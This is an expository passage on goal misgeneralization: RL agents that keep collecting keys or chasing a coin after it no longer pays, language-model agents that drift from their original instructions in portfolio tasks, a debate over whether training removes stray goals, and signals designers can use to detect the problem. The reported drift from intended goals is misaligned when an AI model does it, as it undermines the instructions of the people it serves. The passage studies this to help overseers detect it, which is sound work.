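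The agents took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Some also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in their own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Training ran for 200 million steps, and the behaviour was consistent across ten runs with different random seeds.

A likely reason is that every key was useful in training. A policy that always collects every key loses no reward when keys are scarce, so training does not discourage it. Langosco and colleagues add that keys come up more often than rewards, which may make collecting keys easier to learn than opening chests.

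This early result shows that an agent can learn to pursue a subgoal beyond the point where it is useful, but it doesn't test what happens when the final goal loses its reward. The chests still gave reward, and only the number of useful keys changed. The paper doesn't report how many keys were wasted, only a curve in which reward is much lower on the test mazes than in training. Because the weights were fixed, it also doesn't show whether further training would have removed the habit.

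Another of their experiments shows that an agent's stored values can fail to predict what it will do. In the game CoinRun, a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agents had a policy and a separate value network. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The value network gave its highest estimate to standing just left of the wall, but the policy moved the agent through the wall all 114 times. In an agent like this, the value for the key could be correct while the policy still sent the agent to fetch it.

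In CoinRun, agents went for the coin far more often in the test when the researchers had placed it at random in just 2% of training levels. In a maze with cheese, however, the agent kept heading for the corner where the cheese used to be until the cheese had appeared across a fairly large region during training. The researchers didn't test whether more varied training helped with keys and chests.

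### Language models and goals that have ended

Language-model agents are usually in the same position because their weights don't change while they work. Any revision has to come through the text they are given, such as instructions and the record of what they have done so far.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closest to the key example. A language model navigated a grid where it had to collect a key to open a door blocking the way to its goal, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key no longer had a purpose but still systematically influenced the agent's behaviour. The model might treat an unexplained key as a hint about the task, since its training data includes many stories and games in which keys matter, so the result may not reflect a learned reward for keys.

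*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave agents a simulated investment portfolio and had them work towards an instrumental goal for a while before they had to return to the goal in their original instructions. The longer the instrumental phase lasted, the more the agents drifted from the original goal, and the more often they described their goal differently when the researchers asked. This is the closest evidence that pursuing a means for a long time can make a language model treat it as an end. But the drift happened within one long conversation, with the model's weights fixed, so it came from the text accumulated in that conversation.

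*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) directly tested whether models switch goals. A model spent 15 steps maximising profit, then 10 steps with the goal of minimising emissions, under pressure against whichever goal was active. The researchers counted a model as having switched if its average drift from the profit goal in those 10 steps was above 0.8. Results differed widely between model families, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting switched well.

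Newer models have since been released, so these results may not describe current ones. Neither portfolio study removes the reward for an end and then checks whether the agent still pursues the means. Profit and emissions are two separate goals, and the instructions, rather than a reward, determine which one is active. The studies therefore show how well models follow a new instruction, not whether they notice that an old means no longer leads to a reward.

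### Does further training remove a stray goal?

If a designer keeps training the agent, the useless key might eventually lose its appeal without any special measure. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, an essay on an online AI alignment forum, defends a strong version of this idea. A "wrapper-mind" is an agent in which one fixed goal governs everything else. The essay argues that training keeps changing an agent until it needs little further correction. In a varied environment, any goal other than the training reward will sooner or later waste resources and lower the agent's score, so training will weaken that goal "with update-strength proportional to how distracting a goal is".

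Critics hold that reward shapes an agent's dispositions without becoming what the agent pursues. A reward at the chest strengthens whatever the agent was doing beforehand, such as heading for keys. Training also can't distinguish an agent that pursues the reward from one that pursues something that always came with it, since both can do equally well, a point also made in a reply beneath the essay. Other replies are that an agent that stops exploring receives few corrections, and that more varied training might teach an agent more about the reward without making it care about the reward. The most damaging reply seems to be that the argument is circular, because whenever a stray goal survives, the argument's defender can answer that the training wasn't varied enough.

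The essay's author concedes that training would only approximate the intended goal and might stop halfway, but expects the approximation to improve as the environment becomes more varied.

The key example shows where the disagreement matters for revision:

- **The bench gives 0.1 and the agent sometimes tries it.** Both sides should expect the habit to fade. The policy-gradient formula agrees that the push is proportional to the cost, but it also multiplies the cost by p(1 − p), so a firm habit can survive for a very long time even when it is expensive.
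- **The bench gives 0.** The key costs nothing, so training has no reason to remove it on either view.
- **The weights are fixed and the agent learns that the chest is empty.** An agent that pursues the reward itself, and knows what the key is for, will stop taking the key at once. An agent with a disposition to take keys will carry on. Here the two sides predict different behaviour, and the answer decides whether an accurate alarm is enough.
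- **The agent trains on its internal reward, with 0.3 for the key and a bench worth 0.2.** The push is now p(1 − p) × 0.1 in favour of the key, so further training strengthens the mistake.

The essay's argument applies to whichever reward drives the updates. In the last case, that reward is the faulty one, and the key's appeal can be removed only by a process outside the agent, one that uses the true reward. For example, a designer could compare several agents by their true reward and keep the best.

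Varied training also helps only if the agent can tell the situations apart. Suppose the chest is empty in 2% of training episodes. If the agent can see the chest from the key, it can learn to skip the key in those episodes. If it can't, the key is worth 0.98 on average and taking it every time is the right policy, so the agent learns nothing about what to do when the chest is always empty.

### Signals from outside the agent

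When no stream inside the agent reveals the problem, the most direct thing for the designer to measure is the total true reward. For the agent with the internal reward of 0.3, this total falls from 1 to 0 when the chest fails, and the GLR test would raise an alarm at the third empty chest. In the three-state task, the total is −1 from the start of the agent's stay at the means, so a test for change detects nothing. The designer has to compare the total with a benchmark, such as the best policy's 0.186 per step or the 0 that an agent gets by never leaving the common state.

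Measuring the true reward may take a lot of work. Designers often learn a reward function from people because they can't write down the true one, so they would have to ask people to judge a sample of the agent's results. The judges also need to know about the change, because a person who still believes the chest is full will keep choosing the clip in which the agent takes the key.

A simpler signal is how much work the agent spends on the means per unit of reward. If an agent used to take one key per full chest and now takes keys without getting any reward, a count will show it. For a search agent, the designer could count tool calls per correct answer. Such a count reveals even a habit that doesn't lower the total reward, but the designer has to know which actions are means.

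Tests can then show where the key's value comes from. The test in the previous section kept the agent away from the key after the change. Here the designer leaves the agent in the whole house for a long time with the chest empty, and changes what the bench gives. The table assumes that the agent had learned to take the key before the chest failed and that it still tries the bench occasionally.

| Where the key's worth sits | Bench gives 0.2 | Bench gives 0.4 |
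| --- | --- | --- |
| A cached value still in training | Bench | Bench |
| An internal reward of 0.3 for the key | Key | Bench |
| A habit in a policy that stores no values | Key for a long time, then the bench | The same, in about half the time |
| A system whose weights no longer change | Key | Key |

An agent with an internal reward for the key stops taking it once the penalty for doing so passes a fixed level, and the designer can infer the size of the reward from that level. A habit fades under any penalty, at a speed that depends on the penalty's size. If the agent still takes the key at a penalty of 0.2 after a very long run, the designer should edit the reward function, since neither more training nor a better detector will change the choice.
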